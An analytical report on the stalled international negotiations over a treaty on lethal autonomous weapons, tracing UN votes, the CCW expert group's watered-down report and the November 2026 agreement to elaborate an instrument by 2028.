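China, Russia and the United States have stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster munition treaties. They could do the same with a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch relies on stigma to influence countries that stay outside a treaty. In 2022 it reported that many of the 47 countries that held cluster munitions and had not joined the convention banning them were phasing them out. It also pointed out that users and producers sometimes join negotiations, as more than half of the world's cluster munition stockpilers did for that convention. The nuclear weapons ban treaty is a less encouraging precedent. The absence of the nuclear-armed states made an ambitious text easier to agree, but the treaty bound none of the countries that had the weapons.

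India's statement contains some evidence for each side. India has not joined the landmine ban because it sees a legitimate defensive role for mines, especially for states with long borders. It still says it is committed to eliminating them eventually, and it observes a moratorium on exporting them, roughly as one would expect if the ban had influenced a state that hasn't joined it. But the obligations India says it has fulfilled, such as ending production of mines that detectors can't find, come from the CCW protocol, which reflects the "legitimate defense requirements of States".

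More recently, some European countries have withdrawn from the landmine treaty over threats from Russia (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, Reuters, 2026). The withdrawals show that the norm has limits even among states that had accepted it as law. A government that fears invasion may leave a ban, particularly when the likely invader never joined. This weakens the stigma argument, probably more so for autonomous weapons, whose military value is still rising. The treaty has still had an effect, since its members had destroyed more than 55 million mines by 2022, according to Human Rights Watch.

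Membership also doesn't guarantee restraint, so keeping Russia in the talks would secure its signature at best. Russia belongs to the CCW's landmine protocol and affirmed its respect for the protocol at the November 2024 meeting. At the same meeting, 46 states expressed deep concern about reports that Russia was failing to comply with its CCW obligations in Ukraine.

### The rule or the opposition?

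The CCW's parties have made binding law under the consensus rule. They adopted protocols on blinding lasers in 1995 and explosive remnants of war in 2003, and in between they extended the existing rules to civil wars (ICRC, 2023). Under the same rule, they failed to ban landmines and declined to negotiate on cluster munitions. So the rule can't be the whole explanation for the deadlock over autonomous weapons.

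The successes seem to differ from the failures in how much the major armies wanted to keep the weapon. The 1995 protocol banned a weapon that was still emerging. The 2003 protocol deals mainly with clearing up after fighting and bans nothing. Landmines and cluster munitions were in wide use. Autonomous weapons are closer to those, since several powers are investing heavily in them.

Some states also opposed negotiating a treaty in any forum, so a majority vote would not have changed their position. Russia, Israel, Australia, South Korea and the United States indicated in 2018 that they could not support negotiating one through the CCW "or any other process", according to the Future of Life Institute (2018), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies.

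Still, the rule makes a large difference to everyone else. Under majority voting, they can adopt a treaty without the few states that oppose it. Under consensus, they get either no treaty or one that the most reluctant state will accept. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the CCW's parties did agree in November 2026 to "elaborate" an instrument, a word they chose after some countries objected to "negotiate". Human Rights Watch is therefore right that consensus has kept willing states from getting a treaty in Geneva, but its proposed remedy would help only those states.

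Treaty supporters have always been free to negotiate outside the CCW. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, told Reuters in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if the CCW failed to agree. He described this as a risk, though the threat could also give treaty supporters some leverage in Geneva.

Many governments have been reluctant to use another forum. At the November 2024 meeting, 14 states called the CCW the right or the most appropriate forum, including Argentina, France and Luxembourg as well as the United States, India and Israel. Even some supporters of a treaty had told Human Rights Watch privately by 2022 that they were uneasy about leaving. After spending years asking the CCW to act, they feared that starting a rival process while proposals were still on the table there would look like bad faith.

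## What happened after the vote, up to November 2026?

The New York talks took place in May 2025, and the General Assembly then sent the matter back to Geneva. The expert group there finished its report in September 2026. In November the CCW's parties agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Human Rights Watch, which had asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty, called the result disappointing.

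### The New York talks, May 2025

Officials from 96 countries, about half of the UN's members, attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. That was far fewer than the 166 countries that had voted for the resolution creating the talks. But at least two dozen of the countries present had not joined the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a release dated 21 May.

Human Rights Watch used the occasion to widen the debate beyond war. It handed out its April report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, which examines the weapons against the rights to life, peaceful assembly, privacy and remedy, and the principles of dignity and non-discrimination. Docherty also gave a statement on the legal issues. *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, says she expected the weapons to spread to policing and border control.

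The report is firmer about peaceful assembly than about privacy. It calls autonomous weapons systems incompatible with the right to peaceful assembly, as Common Dreams reported, because they would have difficulty telling peaceful protesters from violent ones, and because fear of them could keep people from protesting at all. It argues only that the weapons "could" violate the right to privacy, since developing and training their AI components would probably require mass surveillance. The need for surveillance depends a lot on the weapon, since a ship's gun that recognises incoming missiles hardly needs data about people.

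Several governments raised similar points. Algeria said the weapons challenged the right to life by removing human judgement from decisions to kill, and El Salvador and Ireland agreed. Austria, Costa Rica and Guatemala were among those worried about who would answer for unlawful attacks. Human Rights Watch reported that many states called for a treaty and that most of them wanted a strict ban on unpredictable systems.

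Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their call for a treaty by 2026. Wareham asked states to commit to opening negotiations in 2025, but no talks opened that year.

### The Assembly turns back to Geneva

The Assembly adopted its next resolution on autonomous weapons, 80/57, on 1 December 2025. It has four operative paragraphs, compared with 12 in the 2024 text. Its main request was that the CCW complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The last paragraph put autonomous weapons on the Assembly's provisional agenda for 2026.

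Treaty supporters gained a little from the wording. In 2024 the Assembly had mentioned treaty negotiations only in the preamble, as something Guterres wanted. Now it referred to future negotiations in its own request. But the phrase sets no date for them and does not require them to produce a binding text.

The First Committee had approved the draft on 6 November by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly's vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. Compared with the Assembly's vote a year earlier, support was almost unchanged, with two fewer votes in favour, but votes against doubled from three to six and abstentions fell by more than half.

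The American position on related talks had hardened by then. In the same session, the United States voted against a separate resolution on artificial intelligence in the military, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, the United Nations reported. In 2024 the United States had accepted informal talks on autonomous weapons in New York. The resolution it now opposed arranged informal exchanges in Geneva, so a preference for Geneva can't explain its vote.

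Meanwhile, the CCW was poorly placed to take on more work. Its annual meeting on 12 November 2025 lasted half an hour. The parties had struggled to find a country willing to chair it and had dropped the planned three-day agenda, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025). The coalition saw this as part of an effort to undermine the convention.

At the same meeting, Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined a statement calling the expert group's draft a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument, which brought the number of supporters to 46. Some of the 46 had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, so support was not limited to countries that would never build them.

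### The experts' report, September 2026

The expert group worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revised as governments commented. Early in 2026 Human Rights Watch called the text a good basis for negotiations but found its prohibitions weak. It said the first five paragraphs of the section on prohibitions and obligations largely repeated existing humanitarian law. It asked again for explicit bans on systems that target people or inherently lack meaningful human control. It also objected that the text no longer included a passage requiring a weapon's effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for its use.

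By the group's last session, which opened on 31 August, the draft again had provisions on those four qualities. Docherty welcomed them on 1 September in a statement published as Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). She gave most attention to a paragraph on human control and judgement. It listed several components:

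- a responsible chain of command, so that a human can assess whether an attack is lawful and ethical;
- limits on the scale of an operation, the type of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements;
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission;
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the system.

This list is more concrete than anything in the Assembly's resolutions. The operator of a loitering munition would have to limit where and for how long it could search for targets, and be able to call it off. The munition's software could not switch targets from tanks to trucks by itself. But the list gives no figures, so two armies could apply it very differently.

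Docherty urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, saying that "anything less would undo the progress" of 12 years of discussion. The group adopted a weaker version in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also narrowed the relevant law from international law as a whole to humanitarian law.

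That last change undid much of what Human Rights Watch had argued for in New York. An instrument confined to humanitarian law would probably do little to regulate police use of the same weapons on protesters. The loss of explainability also matters on the battlefield, because if nobody can explain why a munition selected one vehicle over another, its commander will find it harder to account for that attack or judge the next one in advance.

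The report did keep a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapons system. It affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

Human Rights Watch called this "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations", which is hard to reconcile with Docherty's warning four days earlier. But the organisation had not changed its mind about the content, since it said the text was "significantly watered down".

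Docherty had also said that missing elements, such as a ban on targeting people, could be left to negotiations. The organisation seems to have cared most about getting negotiations started, and rejecting the report would have given opponents a reason to delay them. The drawback is that under the consensus rule, supporters can restore the deleted passages only if the states that deleted them agree.

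In October 2026 the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons for the fourth year running. The draft resolution received 163 yes votes, according to the Stop Killer Robots coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, seven more than in 2025 but one fewer than in 2023. The full Assembly voted on the earlier drafts in December of each year, so the October figure is comparable with the previous committee votes, not with the Assembly's 164 or 166.

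### The Review Conference, November 2026

Four days before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva, Human Rights Watch called for decisive action. It warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" to fast-moving military technology. It had already explained that decisive action meant a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument.

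Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed launching negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC asked for binding rules within a year, and Guterres and Pope Leo backed it.

The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on accounts by Politico and NPR, reported that some European governments took positions in between. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts. Germany supported an "international instrument" but not a binding protocol.

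The conference began on 16 November with another procedural dispute, when Russia objected to the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*) that the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. He added that the conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules of procedure. As in 2024, delegations carried on informally.

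The parties announced a deal at about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. In Rauf's account, they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over 2027 and 2028, and dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" because Russia insisted. The expert group will report in 2028. According to Stanciuc, the decision places the instrument under international humanitarian law and does not mention legal force.

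The wording is a small advance on earlier mandates. In 2021 the parties told the group to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 they asked for elements of an instrument, and now they want the instrument itself. The two-year timetable is closer to what treaty supporters wanted than to the American proposal. But the opponents of a treaty gave up nothing on legal force. The text could become a protocol or voluntary guidelines, and any party can block it at the end.

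Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States opposed binding rules, as Russia did. Britain, Japan and South Korea had earlier joined the United States in proposing draft articles that included prohibitions, so they presumably objected more to a legal obligation than to limits as such. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing, according to a Brazilian diplomat.

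Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing", according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Stop Killer Robots said the watered-down mandate did not genuinely open the way to a binding instrument.

The conference's president, Julien Thöni, was more hopeful. He said the 128 parties had agreed to start drafting and now had to work out which weapons humanitarian law could ban and which it should regulate. This is in substance the two-tier approach, although the parties had removed the term. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the deal a "significant achievement". She conceded that it could be seen as either progress or a shortfall, since Guterres had wanted a binding agreement in 2026.

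A diplomat who attended was hopeful but more guarded. The military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, the diplomat told Reuters, "but at least it remains a possibility". The Jerusalem Post carried the story as *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Human Rights Watch could agree with the diplomat and still be disappointed, because it had asked for a commitment.

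Timing is another reason for its impatience. According to ABC News, activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflicts, though armies have not deployed them widely. If that is right, the two years of drafting may be when many armies decide whether to rely on such weapons.

### Why the counts of supporters differ

Campaigners gave several figures for support between 2025 and 2026. They look inconsistent, but they answer different questions.

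| States | Date | Who gave the figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 129 | April 2025 | Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic | Support for the call to negotiate a binding treaty |
| 46 | November 2025 | Stop Killer Robots | Agreement that the Geneva draft is a sufficient basis for negotiations |
| 76 | September 2026 | Human Rights Watch | Support for moving to negotiations |
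| 98 | November 2026 | Stop Killer Robots | Support for a legally binding instrument, midway through the Review Conference |

The first figure is probably the source of the "more than 120" that Human Rights Watch used in May 2025. (The CCW's 128 parties are a separate count.) Being included in the first figure requires the least commitment, since a government can favour a treaty in principle without accepting a particular draft, forum or starting date, as Argentina's position in 2024 showed.

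The September count of 76 uses a stricter standard because it includes only governments that supported the move to negotiations after the expert group had finished its work. It is 30 higher than the November 2025 count of 46. Some of the increase is probably real growth, but the earlier figure counts signatures to one joint statement, and the later one may include support expressed in other ways.

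Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the November figure, which counts states that want legally binding rules. This number may be higher than 76 because some states want binding rules but hesitate to begin negotiating them immediately. Governments may also have changed their positions in the two months between the counts. The "around 100" that Reuters reported and the "nearly 100" in The Brussels Times are probably the same count, rounded.

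Campaigners compiled all four figures in the table and had to decide which statements qualified. The General Assembly's totals are official, but a government that opposed a treaty could still vote yes there, as in 2024. Of the 76 states in the September count, 70 were parties to the CCW, which is the figure that matters for the convention's own procedures.
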